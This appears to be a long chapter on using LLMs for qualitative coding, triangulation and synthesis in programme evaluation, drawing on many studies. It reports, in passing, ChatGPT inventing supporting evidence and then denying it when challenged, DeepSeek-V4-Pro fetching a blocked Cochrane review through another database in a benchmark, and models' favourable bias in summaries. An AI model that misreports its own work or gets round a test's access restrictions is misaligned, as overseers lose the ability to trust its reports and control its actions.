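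The model's answers then showed two biases. They stuck too closely to any examples in a question, so the team asked those questions again without the examples. They also emphasised what the centres did well and underreported difficulties, so the team paired each question with one about barriers. This positivity bias is a particular danger in programme evaluation because it will make most programmes look better than they are. The team also required a quotation for every statement and used a script to confirm that each quotation was in the transcripts.

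A genuine quotation can still mislead. The researchers and the LLM sometimes picked the same words, but the LLM often treated one person's remark as true of the whole centre. It also saw only excerpts, so when a centre's interviews hardly touched on a subject, it returned loosely related material. A researcher would have noted that the subject was missing and why. The team ended up using the output mainly to find passages, and often went back to the full transcripts to interpret them.

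The team's estimate of the time saved is probably too high. One researcher needed 20 hours to code three interviews for four codes and summarise the results. The team extrapolated from this that coding everything by hand would take 93 working weeks. The calculation multiplies the coding time by the number of codes as well as the number of interviews, as though a coder reread each transcript for every code, but most coders apply many codes in one reading. The team measured savings only on a different task, writing summaries across centres, where one researcher saved 30% of the time and another saved 55%.

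Evaluators at Itad had similar experiences with commercial tools. Perry, Moses and Pinter (2026) describe three cases from their own firm in *The evaluator's guide to generative AI*, but do not give error rates.

In the first, Microsoft's Copilot extracted evidence from hundreds of proposals to a Wellcome Trust climate and health fund. Staff later checked about 15% of the proposals from the first two years. They rated the extracts strong on completeness, relevance and accuracy, and found no fabrications. This was better than the World Bank's low score for extraction. Itad had the advantage of later tools and of prompts built around definitions and model answers, but it also assessed its own work.

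Copilot's counts of how often something occurred were inconsistent, so the team discarded them and used spreadsheet formulas. Copilot also misclassified proposals when a criterion depended on context or the wording was ambiguous, and the team coded some of these by hand. Its summaries tended to describe every applicant as meeting the criteria, which made them nearly useless for evaluating how a fund chooses its grantees, because they blurred the difference between proposals that won money and those that didn't.

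The second case was the final evaluation of the MacArthur Foundation's ten-year, $154 million anti-corruption programme in Nigeria. A tool called CoLoop transcribed more than 50 interviews with only minor mistakes. The team had hoped it would also replace manual coding, but its themes were too simple to answer the evaluation questions, even after several rounds of new prompts. The evaluators then coded every transcript by hand, uploaded the coded excerpts and successfully used CoLoop to look for patterns within one code at a time.

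In the third case, the team used several tools on interviews and around 450 documents from African grantees. The team decided against the automatic coding in MAXQDA, a program for qualitative analysis, because it "significantly over-coded transcripts", meaning that it labelled far too many passages. Over-coding tends to raise recall and lower precision.

In July 2026, CGIAR's evaluators found the same fault in MAXQDA, along with duplicate codes. They still use it and report that it saves time and makes their coding more consistent. The two organisations may differ in how much cleaning they will accept. Reviewers can delete surplus labels more easily than they can find missing ones, as long as the surplus is small enough to check properly.

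Over-coding is hard to spot in summary figures. In *Affording Process Auditability with QualAnalyzer* (2026), an LLM coded interviews from an earlier study of how researchers look after their data. The LLM and the original researchers each found the theme of consent in 15 transcripts, which the paper describes as a close match. But the LLM had only 23 transcripts and the researchers had 30, so the rates were 65% and 50%. Only a transcript-by-transcript comparison would show whether the LLM over-coded or the missing interviews differed from the rest.

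### Can a second LLM mark the first?

Human coding is expensive, so teams are tempted to have another LLM check the coding. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI judge with human raters. Five models, including GPT-5.1, wrote one-sentence interpretations of 712 excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by then an old model, scored all of them, and trained raters scored a sample of 60.

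The raters liked GPT-5.1 best, giving it 4.8 out of 5 for coherence, 3.8 for accuracy and 3.5 for preserving nuance. All five models wrote clearly but lost some of the meaning. The ranking is uncertain because the sample had only 12 interpretations per model.

The AI judge gave a perfect coherence score to 59 of the 60. It also judged faithfulness by a different standard from the raters. When an interviewer said "oh my god, that's a lot", one model wrote that she was astonished. The raters gave this 4.9 on average, but the judge gave it 2 because the speaker had not explicitly said so. When someone muttered "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay", a model wrote that the speaker was describing extensive experience as an educator. The raters gave this 2.2, but the judge gave it 5.

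Han and colleagues suggest using AI judges to eliminate weak models and having people assess the rest. Their human raters also often disagreed with each other, and only the average of three raters was acceptably reliable. A newer AI judge might do better, but a team would need to collect the human ratings it was trying to avoid in order to find out.

Naming the models used to code data is easier than measuring their errors. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) discloses that its team used seven LLMs to code and label data, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from 2024. The disclosure says that the team closely monitored all outputs, but it gives no recall or precision, so readers can't tell how far off a percentage based on these labels might be.

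### Correcting the count with a hand-coded sample

If a team does code a sample by hand, it can do more than publish an error rate. It can correct the result. The LLM codes every text, people code a random sample of the same texts, and the team combines the two:

Corrected estimate = AI average over all texts + average of (human code − AI code) over the sample

The second term estimates the AI's average error. In the maize example, half the interviews come from each of the two districts, and the LLM codes 40% of respondents in each as satisfied. People code a random sample and find that the LLM is right on average on the plain but overstates satisfaction by 24 points in the hills. The corrected figures are 40 + 0 = 40% for the plain and 40 − 24 = 16% for the hills.

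The team has to calculate the correction for each district separately. If it pools the sample, it will find that the LLM overstates by 12 points on average. Subtracting 12 points from 40% gives 28%, which is correct for all the farmers together but wrong for each of the two districts. So the sample must contain enough texts from every group the evaluation will compare, and the team must choose those groups before drawing it.

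Statisticians call the method prediction-powered inference, after a 2023 paper in *Science* by Angelopoulos and colleagues. Overton demonstrates it on 2,210 short texts that people had rated from 0 (very negative) to 4 (very positive). The true average was 2.053. Using only 200 of the human ratings gives an estimate of 2.160, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.975 to 2.345. Adding an LLM's ratings of the other 2,010 texts gives 2.055, with an interval from 1.954 to 2.156. The second estimate is so close to the true average partly by luck, but the narrower interval is a real improvement. Without the LLM, people would have had to rate about 670 texts to get an interval that narrow.

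As Overton notes, the interval is valid however bad the LLM is. But it may not be narrower than the interval from the human codes alone. Suppose a team has thousands of hill interviews and people code 100 of them. If the LLM's mistakes all consist of coding satisfaction where there is none, the corrected figure of 16% has a margin of error of about 8 points, compared with about 7 for the 100 human codes alone, because the LLM's codes add more noise than information. On the plain, if the LLM's codes almost always match the human ones, they remove most of a 10-point margin. PPI++, the refined version that Overton uses, deals with this by giving the AI codes less weight where they predict the human codes badly.

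This changes the choice that Ashwin and colleagues posed between using an LLM and training a classifier on human codes. A biased LLM can still be useful for estimating percentages if a team has a random sample of good human codes for each group. The method also gives human coders the definite task of coding some texts carefully, without seeing what the LLM chose, instead of approving thousands of labels one by one.

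The correction applies to averages and doesn't identify which texts the LLM got wrong, so it doesn't help with decisions about individual proposals. A random sample can also miss rare themes. If 1% of farmers mention being humiliated by a trainer, a sample of 200 interviews has about a one in seven chance of containing none of them. The correction holds only for the model and prompt that produced the codes, so a team that changes either has to have the LLM recode everything, including the sample.

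It also assumes that the human codes are right. If the villager praised the training because an official was listening, and the transcript doesn't mention him, both the LLM and the human coder will record satisfaction. Their codes match, so the correction leaves the error in place. The same happens with a mistranslation if the human coders work from the English text. Human coders should work from the best evidence available, which may mean the recording or a call to the interviewer. The LLM can still use the transcripts.

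Checking a sample of the coding won't fix a bad list of themes. If the list has no code for shame, the human coders and the LLM will both file the farmers' remarks about it under "delivery". The team could then report a recall and precision of 1 and still miss why people left. To prevent this, someone who knows the villages should read a few transcripts before the team settles the list, and someone should keep reading whatever ends up under "other".

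## Triangulation: weighing sources against each other

Triangulation, the testing of a finding against sources or methods that could have shown it to be wrong, takes its name from surveying, where bearings taken from two known points fix the position of a third. The sociologist Norman Denzin distinguished four kinds in *The Research Act* (1970):

- Data: comparing evidence from different people, places or times, such as farmers who finished the maize training and farmers who left.
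- Investigators: having different people collect or interpret the evidence, such as two evaluators who read the interviews separately.
- Theories: testing rival explanations on the same evidence, such as whether the training or good rain raised the yields.
- Methods: comparing different ways of finding out, such as asking farmers about their harvest and weighing it.

Checking a quotation against its document and counting the sources that agree are both simpler than triangulation and easily mistaken for it. If an LLM writes that yields rose by 30% and cites the ministry's annual report, a reader can open the report and confirm that the LLM copied the figure correctly, but the ministry may still be wrong. A newspaper and a donor's newsletter may give the same figure only because both took it from the ministry's press release.

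### Why copies add nothing

Suppose the team starts with even odds that the training worked, and each source is twice as likely to report success if the training worked as if it didn't. The odds are the probability that the training worked divided by the probability that it didn't, so they start at 1. The first report of success doubles them to 2. If the second and third sources also report success, and made their own observations, the odds double to 4 and then to 8. Odds of 8 mean a probability of 8/9, or about 89%, that the training worked.

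If all three sources copied one press release, the first report still doubles the odds. The other two would have repeated the press release whether or not the training worked, so they don't change the odds. The odds stay at 2 to 1, a probability of 2/3, however many more copies are added.

Sources are independent when a mistake in one doesn't make the same mistake in another more likely. Good sources usually agree even when they are independent, because they describe the same fields.

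Many sources are only partly independent. For example, two trainers may visit different farms but use the same faulty scales. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much weight to give such reports when each is right 65% of the time. The correlation in the table measures how strongly reports tend to be right or wrong together, and the last column applies their weights to a team that starts with even odds.

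| Correlation between reports | Independent reports that three agreeing reports are worth | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3.0 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 69% |
| 1 (copies) | 1.0 | 65% |

Even a modest correlation removes most of what the second and third reports would have added.

Sources can also share an error without copying or meeting each other. A trainer who wants her contract renewed, an official who wants a second round of funding, and a farmer who wants to stay on the list for subsidised seed all have a reason to report success. Interviewing forty farmers instead of one helps little if the same official is present at every interview.

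### What an AI system needs to know

To weigh documents this way, a system needs to know who wrote each one, for whom, and from what data. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes a useful rule about data in its instructions for an AI judge, which must trace each source to its "evidence root", where its support for the claim ultimately comes from. Two reports based on one dataset have the same root, but two reporters who each interviewed witnesses to the same event have different roots, because either could expose the other's mistake.

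For the claim that maize yields rose, the team's files might look like this:

| Document | Who wrote it, and for whom | Where its yield figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Annual report | Ministry staff, for parliament | Trainers' estimates |
| Newspaper article | A reporter, for the public | The ministry's press release, which used the trainers' estimates |
| Progress report | Programme managers, for the donor | Trainers' estimates |
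| Harvest survey | The evaluation team, for the donor | Maize weighed in a sample of fields |

The four documents draw on only two original sources. A team can label each document with its original source, and an LLM can probably draft many of the labels from title pages and methods annexes.

Software can also look for copied text, but it misses much of what evaluators need to find. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, ran a standard detector on 200,000 English-language news articles and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy in another outlet. In a separate test, the detector recognised 92% of reprints that the researchers had trimmed as newspapers do, but none of the articles that an LLM had reworded. Another method, which checks whether a report names any new people, places or organisations, was good at recognising the LLM's rewrites but recognised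 only 17% of the real articles that drew on a shared source. A progress report rarely copies a ministry word for word, so someone usually has to read the annex or ask the writer where a figure came from.

Labels can also be wrong. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that naming a source changes how much weight a model gives to evidence, even when the attribution is unverified. If a programme manager labels her own estimate "independent survey", the LLM may give it as much weight as a real one. Interests are harder to label than authorship, because the title page doesn't show that the manager's next contract depends on the result.

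### How LLMs handle repeated and conflicting sources

Without such labels, repetition can strongly sway an LLM. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people and organisations, each attributed to an invented source. The models tended to choose a government agency's version over a newspaper's, and a newspaper's over that of a private person or a social media user. But when the researchers showed the social media user's version twice, the models switched to it, although the repetition added no new source. Telling the models to disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order of preference.

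Even the original order would be a poor guide for an evaluator. A farmer is at least as good a witness as a ministry to what happened in the farmer's field, and the ministry has a stake in the answer. Schuster and colleagues warn that lobbyists can capture institutions and that marginalised people are sometimes more credible than the official view. They also tested fairly small models and had them answer without reasoning first, so larger current models may behave differently.

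*Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) found that ordinary retrieval systems treated all the documents they found as equally valid, and that supplying background on the media outlets improved their answers. Metales and colleagues tested how well four models use such information by asking them whether each of 80 false claims about invented people was true. The models accepted almost none of the claims without a supporting report. The table gives the share they accepted after reading news reports from invented outlets.

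| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three identical reports, with a note that they are one source | Three identical reports, with a table of their origins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% | 42% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 1% |

The two small models at the top treated copies much like independent reports, and the note made no significant difference to them. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded strongly to both the note and the table. It overreacted to the note, accepting 64% of the claims with one report but none with three copies noted as coming from one source, although the evidence is the same. This seems to be because it had to answer "true" or "false". When the researchers also allowed "unsure", it chose that for 89% of the claims with one report and for all of them with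 the note. A team that asks an LLM whether sources support a finding should therefore let it answer that they are inconclusive.

Newer models can do the calculation almost perfectly if someone supplies the numbers. Shao and colleagues told models how reliable each report was, which reports shared a source and how strongly they were correlated. At a correlation of 0.3, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both correctly gave three agreeing reports the weight of 1.7 independent ones. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave them a weight of 2.6 and counted three exact copies as 2.9 reports instead of one.

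The same experiment showed that the common advice to "count each source once" can make estimates less accurate. In some of the tests, three reports carried the same source label but were independent. Opus and Sol followed the instruction exactly, and their estimates went from almost perfect to typically off by about 20 percentage points. An evaluator would make the same mistake by treating ten farmers as one source because their interviews are all in a file called "project interviews", even though each farmer is describing their own harvest.

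Evaluation documents don't state their correlations, so these results show only that the best models can combine evidence once someone has worked out how the sources are related. Medical research provides a more realistic test. One clinical trial often produces several papers, just as one household survey can produce a mid-term review, a final report and a policy brief. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5 which of two papers came from an independent trial, and it answered correctly ten times out of ten on each of three medical topics. But when they asked it in separate sessions to combine the evidence, it counted a second paper from the same trial as independent support five times out of five on every topic.

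On two further topics, the researchers labelled each paper with its trial and told GPT-5.5 to combine the evidence trial by trial. This reduced the error rate from four in five to zero. Five topics are too few to estimate how common the problem is, but the remedy takes little work to copy. A team can have an LLM group its documents by the original source of their evidence, have a person correct the groups, and only then ask what the evidence supports.

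The choice of model can also affect which source an AI analysis favours. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models disputes between two sources, then swapped the sources' track records. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.8-27B could all identify the source with the better record at least 99% of the time, but the swap shifted GPT-6 Sol's choices by 100 percentage points, GPT-5.4's by 6 and Qwen's by none. Whether the evidence was independent shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 70 points and GPT-6 Sol's by less than one. The disputes had no correct answer, so the results don't show which model weighs evidence best. However, a team that changes models during an evaluation could reverse a finding without any new evidence.

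### Can several models act as several investigators?

Treating agreement among three LLMs as investigator triangulation would be reasonable if the models made different mistakes. A team may be tempted to do this because adding an LLM costs very little compared with weeks of pay for a second evaluator.

Several studies have found that different AI models often make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement is to be expected because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and people choose those too. But the more accurate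 models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Using three of the best models therefore doesn't guarantee that their errors will differ.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) provides a rough comparison with people. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while the figure for human forecasters is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. Shao and colleagues quote a formula that turns such correlations into an equivalent number of independent sources:

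Independent sources = number of sources ÷ (1 + (number of sources − 1) × correlation)

Three models with a correlation of 0.77 count as about 1.2 independent models (3 ÷ 2.54). Three people with a correlation of 0.2 count as about 2.1 independent people. These figures are approximate because the formula assumes errors of similar size that follow a bell curve.

Taking a majority vote among models doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The vote may have done worse partly because it included weak models. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, so the majority often rejected a correct answer that was available.

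These studies used exam questions and forecasts, and models may differ more from each other when they interpret interviews. Even so, three models given the same transcripts would all miss anything the transcripts leave out, such as the fact that an official was in the room during an interview.

Disagreement between models is more useful than agreement because it shows that at least one model is wrong or the evidence is ambiguous. A team can use disagreements to choose which passages people should read first. For investigator triangulation in Denzin's sense, the team still needs someone who might see the matter differently, such as the interviewer or a colleague from the hills, and who forms a view before seeing the models' conclusions.

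### Consensus and promotional language

Some evaluators suspect that LLMs make conflicting evidence look more consistent and more favourable than it is. Sagmeister argues that AI "synthesises toward consensus", adopts the promotional tone of policy documents, takes stated intentions at face value and misses political dynamics that an experienced evaluator would notice. The Independent Evaluation Group gives a similar warning about promotional information. Both draw on experience and give no measurements.

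Two measured results fit these claims. GPT-4o showed a positivity bias in the study of American health centres, and Copilot's summaries of proposals to the Wellcome Trust's fund were uniformly favourable. Both cases concern summaries of interviews or proposals, so they support the claim about favourable language better than the claim about consensus. A team could test both claims with its own model. To test for the effect of favourable language, it could write two versions of a report with identical facts, one in neutral language and one in the language of a press release, and compare the LLM's ratings. To test for consensus, it could supply two documents that directly contradict each other and check whether the summary reports the contradiction.

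Evaluation reports had a problem with positivity before LLMs. Sagmeister writes of "creeping inflation" in UN evaluations, but the 2023 article he cites introduces a way to measure positivity and does not claim that it rose over time. The evidence is stronger that positivity depends on who orders the report. Eckhard, Jankauskas and Leuschner, in *Institutional design and biases in evaluation reports by international organizations*, studied 1,082 reports that nine UN organisations published between 2012 and 2020. They used a text classifier to sort almost a million sentences into positive, negative and neutral statements about the work being evaluated. The classifier agreed with human coders on 89% of test sentences.

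In executive summaries, 55% of the non-neutral sentences were positive when the units that ran the programmes had commissioned the evaluation, and 46% were positive when a central evaluation office had. The gap was still 9 percentage points after the researchers allowed for differences between organisations and years, or about five or six more positive sentences in a typical summary. It was 5 points in a model that instead adjusted for factors such as an organisation's size and performance and the type of activity. Whether member states or senior managers controlled the evaluation office's budget, staff and agenda made no systematic difference.

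These figures don't prove that the more positive reports were wrong. Operating units may commission evaluations of work that really went better, and the measure gives a remark about office furniture the same weight as one about lives saved. But pressure is a plausible explanation, because Eckhard and colleagues cite surveys in which evaluators often reported being pushed to make results look better.

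Even an LLM that summarised all these reports faithfully would reproduce the gap. If central offices evaluated one group of programmes and operating units evaluated another, the second group would look better even if both had done equally well. A team can easily label each report with its commissioning unit and then compare reports commissioned by the same type of unit. The gap was also about half as large in the main text as in the executive summaries, which is a good reason to give an LLM the full reports.

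### What to do with a contradiction

The hill farmers say they use fertiliser, but the dealer has sold almost none. An LLM given both accounts might report that "adoption was moderate", which neither source supports. It is more useful for the team to keep the contradiction and ask what could explain it. The farmers may be saying what the official wants to hear, using up the free fertiliser from the first season, or buying it more cheaply in the market town. Or the dealer may be hiding sales from the tax office.

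An LLM can help draw up this list, which is an easy form of theory triangulation. It can also suggest what the team should expect to find if each explanation is true. But how likely the first explanation is depends on how much the farmers fear the official, and how likely the last is depends on how traders in the district deal with the tax office. People who have worked there may know both, but they may have good reasons not to put either in writing.

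The team has to decide whom to ask next. Another farmer from the same village would add little, because someone who wants to please the official would claim to use fertiliser even if they didn't. The driver who carries goods up from the market town has no obvious stake in the training, and he could tell the team which farmers buy fertiliser elsewhere and which don't buy it at all. Looking in a few storerooms would test whether any free fertiliser is left. An LLM may suggest the driver, but a person has to know him, pay for the trip and judge whether asking questions about the official could get a farmer into trouble.

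Sagmeister recommends analysis workshops, in which evaluators and evaluation office staff critically examine early findings and discuss whether they are plausible. Such a workshop is a sensible place to make these decisions, provided the participants don't all depend on the programme. If they all want a second round of funding, their agreement is little stronger as evidence than one person's opinion.

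A contradiction between sources can itself be a finding. The driver may report that he brings fertiliser only to the villages along the road, which would mean that the farmers near the road were telling the truth and that access to transport matters. In other cases the team runs out of money before it can resolve the contradiction. It then has to either drop the claim about fertiliser or publish both accounts and state that it could not reconcile them. If the donor's decision depends on whether the hill farmers adopted the method, the team should publish both, because the donor may be willing to pay for the missing visit before it pays for a second round.

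## Synthesis: from findings to a judgement

Evaluators use "synthesis" for three tasks. The first is summarising one text, such as the trainers' report on a season. The second is combining many studies or findings, such as a dozen trials of farmer training, to work out what they support together. The third is judging whether a programme was good enough. An LLM that summarises well may combine badly, because combining requires noticing which studies are weak and what they all leave out. Even a flawless combination of the evidence doesn't settle whether the programme was good enough, since an 11% rise in yields may satisfy one donor but not another.

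### From criteria to a verdict

In *The Unruly Logic of Evaluation*, the philosopher Michael Scriven treats arguments for evaluative conclusions as part of informal logic, the study of everyday reasoning that can be good or bad without being a formal proof. His general scheme has four steps, shown here with invented figures for the maize training.

| Step | Question | Maize training |
|---|---|---|
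| Criteria | What would make the programme good? | Higher yields |
| Standards | How much is good enough? | An average gain of at least 10% |
| Performance | What did it achieve? | A gain of 20% on the plain and 2% in the hills |
| Overall judgement | Was it good enough? | Depends on how much each district counts |

Suppose the two districts have the same number of households. If every household counts equally, the average gain is (20 + 2) ÷ 2 = 11%, and the programme meets the standard. If each hill household counts double, the average is (20 + 2 + 2) ÷ 3 = 8%, and the programme fails. Both weightings are defensible, so two donors can agree on every finding and still reach opposite verdicts. A donor that wants the country to grow more maize has no reason to favour the hills, while a donor that wants to reduce poverty may give hill households more weight because it thinks an extra sack matters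 more to a poorer family.

A spreadsheet or an LLM can use the same figures to work out the point at which the verdict changes. If w is the weight of a hill household, the average equals the standard when (20 + 2w) ÷ (1 + w) = 10, which gives w = 1.25. The donor then only has to decide whether a hill household should count for more or less than 1.25 households on the plain.

Scriven distrusted adding up numerical scores because enough small merits can outweigh one serious fault. A team can instead set minimum standards that must be met whatever the other results. If the programme had to raise yields by at least 5% in each district, it would fail however the team weighted its results. A panel of farmers might add a different kind of minimum, such as a rule that trainers must not humiliate elders in public.

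Julian King argues in *Criteria and standards* that every judgement of value uses this logic, whether or not anyone spells it out, and that conclusions are stronger when the reasoning is visible. If a team uploads its findings and asks an LLM whether the training succeeded, the answer will also imply a standard and a weighting, although nobody chose them. The team would do better to state the standard and the weights in its instructions and ask for the result under each.

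Stake, Migotsky and colleagues do not accept Scriven's scheme. In *The evolving syntheses of program value*, they hold that valuing is already part of perceiving and that people refine it by looking again. They doubt that rules for the final step reduce bias, because bias can get into the statements that the rules require. For example, a ministry could settle on the 10% standard after seeing the 11% result.

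Their objection complicates any plan to leave the facts to AI and the values to people. If an LLM summarises the farmers' shame as "some concerns about delivery", it has already reduced how much the shame can count, and the people who later set the weights won't know. They need to see some of the original interviews as well as the table of findings.

### Nine experiments in 2023

The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) was early to test LLMs on its own work, running nine experiments in June 2023, mostly with GPT-4 and ChatGPT. IEG reports that staff compared the output with work colleagues had already done in the usual way.

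Six of the nine tasks went well. GPT-4 labelled sentences as positive or negative with 94.5% accuracy, compared with 86.8% for the office's best earlier model. According to World Bank IEG, ChatGPT wrote code that reproduced a statistical analysis, and its summary of a long evaluation of the Bank's work in Morocco was accurate.

The failures included a literature review in which many of the references did not exist. World Bank IEG also describes a failed synthesis. A data scientist used a plug-in to give ChatGPT the text of six project evaluations about how governments raise revenue, then worked through several rounds of instructions. The result read well and its general messages were appropriate, but the supporting evidence was made up, including activities that were not part of the projects and passages that were not in the reports. When staff pointed this out to ChatGPT, it generated replies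 denying this.

An LLM's account of its own work is also generated text and may be false, which makes the denial less strange. The cause of the inventions is harder to establish. The six evaluation reports were much longer than ChatGPT could take in at once in 2023, so it may never have had the relevant pages in its input. The experiment can't show whether a model with all six reports in its input would also have invented things.

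The office advised against using chatbots to synthesise several sources and suggested that an LLM summarise each report and people do the rest. That was sensible advice for the models of the time. In 2025 the office tested synthesis again with IFAD, and evaluators rated the results 4.20 out of 5 for relevance.

### Summaries that claim more than the study did

Readers can catch an invented example fairly easily by looking for it in the report, but a summary that stretches a true finding is harder to catch. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten LLMs with the original abstracts and articles from leading science and medical journals. They looked for changes from a particular group to people in general, from the past tense to the present, and from a description to a recommendation. The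 table gives the share of texts with at least one such broad claim, for 100 medical abstracts and their summaries. The share was 20% for the abstracts themselves.

| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Most models did worse when told not to introduce inaccuracies. The Claude models were the exception throughout, and their summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. Setting the temperature (how random the output is) to zero cut the odds of a broad claim by 76%.

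People exaggerate too, so Peters and Chin-Yee also compared LLMs' summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries that experts had written for doctors. The odds of containing a broad claim were 4.85 times as high for the LLMs' summaries. If 30% of the experts' summaries contained one, for example, that odds ratio would put the LLMs' share at about 68%, which is a little over twice as high rather than 4.85 times.

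Some of the changes they counted are trivial. Changing "was associated" to "is associated" in a finding that links surgery to less cancer would mislead few readers. Other changes matter more, as in the summary of a trial which found that a diabetes drug controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people who were receiving certain other treatments or none. Llama's summary called the drug effective and safe for young people with the disease.

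The words that a summary drops from an evaluation finding are often its context. "Farmers who owned their land harvested 20% more last season" may become "the training raises yields", and the donor will then expect the same from tenants. The source contains the missing details, so a team can catch the error by checking each claim in the summary against the group, place and period given there.

Newer models may still have this tendency. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), LLMs rated sweeping scientific statements more highly than laypeople or scientists did, and ChatGPT-5 preferred such statements for reporting research, while people clearly disliked them. But the models in that study rated statements rather than summarising reports, so a team would have to test how often its own model overgeneralises findings in summaries.

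### Can LLMs reach the conclusions of expert reviews?

Researchers can test how well LLMs combine studies by comparing their conclusions with those of systematic reviews. In a systematic review, experts search for all the relevant studies by a fixed procedure, judge how reliable each one is and publish a conclusion. Cochrane, an international non-profit organisation, has published thousands of systematic reviews on health care that researchers can use for this comparison.

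*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models on 284 questions drawn from 100 Cochrane reviews. Each question was whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same under one treatment compared with another, and the models could also answer that the effect was uncertain or the data insufficient. The researchers supplied the studies behind each conclusion, so the models did not have to search for them. The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviews' conclusions on 62% of the questions.

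Models did worst where the experts had judged the effect uncertain, because the models tended to give a definite answer. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study supported the experts' answer, but only 41% of the time when none did. Instructions to consider each study's design and grade its evidence did not remove this pattern. Polzak and colleagues conclude that the models lack scepticism towards weak studies.

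That is plausible, but the fall to 41% has other possible causes. DeepSeek V3 classified whether each study pointed to the experts' answer. If it misread a study, that study counted as disagreeing, and the same misreading could also make its final answer wrong. Trials that are each too small to show an effect can also show one when pooled, so matching the experts sometimes takes a calculation more than scepticism. The models also had the full text of only 114 of the 329 articles. Authors seldom describe a trial's flaws in its abstract, so for the rest the models may have lacked the details that made the experts doubtful.

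The models in that test are at least a year and a half old. A harder test from 2026 also requires the AI to find the studies. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, built it from more than 9,000 Cochrane reviews. They blocked access to the reviews themselves, which proved difficult. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used an identifier from its training data to fetch a published review through another database, and the researchers had to close that route. They then split each AI conclusion into single facts and scored it as follows:

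- Precision = share of its facts that the review supports × (1 − share that the review contradicts)
- Recall = share of the facts in the experts' conclusion that it includes

The best of eight systems had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.337. A conclusion can have a low F1 even if few of its statements are false. If an AI conclusion contains ten facts, of which the review supports six, contradicts one and doesn't mention three, its precision is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. If it also includes two of the experts' five main points, its recall is 0.4 and its F1 is 0.46, although only one statement conflicts with the review. Two doctors who applied the precision labels agreed on only 69% of them. Consumer products such as Google's AI Overview, which could read the reviews, scored only between 0.361 and 0.522. The low scores are probably partly due to the strictness of the test, but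 the consumer products also sometimes contradicted a conclusion that was available to them.

The test that most resembles an evaluator's work is a small one. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) tested tools that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.5, using 102 articles that mention a weather pattern called the Spanish plume. A published human review had found that 18 of the articles discussed the plume substantially and 84 mentioned it in passing. All three tools recognised the 18, but they also classed 40% to 79% of the passing mentions as substantial. Each tool then wrote a synthesis. Two experts, who did not know which tool had written which, found the syntheses largely accurate but with little insight.

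One of those experts had led the human review, so he may have been looking for the insights he had reached himself. Even so, the main complaint has changed since 2023, when it was that the AI invented its evidence. The researchers now advise treating an AI synthesis as a list of claims to verify rather than as a draft. This would help an evaluator who has to defend each claim, but the checking takes up much of the time saved.

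Finding the articles was a bigger obstacle than reading them. On the open web, the best of five tools found 42 of the 102 articles. When the researchers repeated the search through a university library's subscriptions, it found 82. Screening can also lose evidence. In one set of 9,695 articles that Madeyski and colleagues reanalysed, the LLM with the highest accuracy would have discarded 63.3% of the relevant ones. Skill in combining studies can't make up for missing evidence, and the problem is worse for evaluators because agencies never release many of the project reports they pay for.

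### One review with AI and one without

The UK government instead compared two people doing the same job. *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Behavioural Insights Team, a research company, had two junior researchers review the evidence on how the spread of technology affects British growth and productivity. They had the same briefing and similar experience, but only one could use AI tools, including ChatGPT 4 and Claude 2. They worked between January and March 2024.

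| Phase | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for studies | 23 | 16 |
| Selecting them | 10 | 14 |
| Analysis | 34 | 15 |
| Synthesis | 32.5 | 18.5 |
| Revisions | 18.25 | 27 |
| Total | 117.75 | 90.5 |

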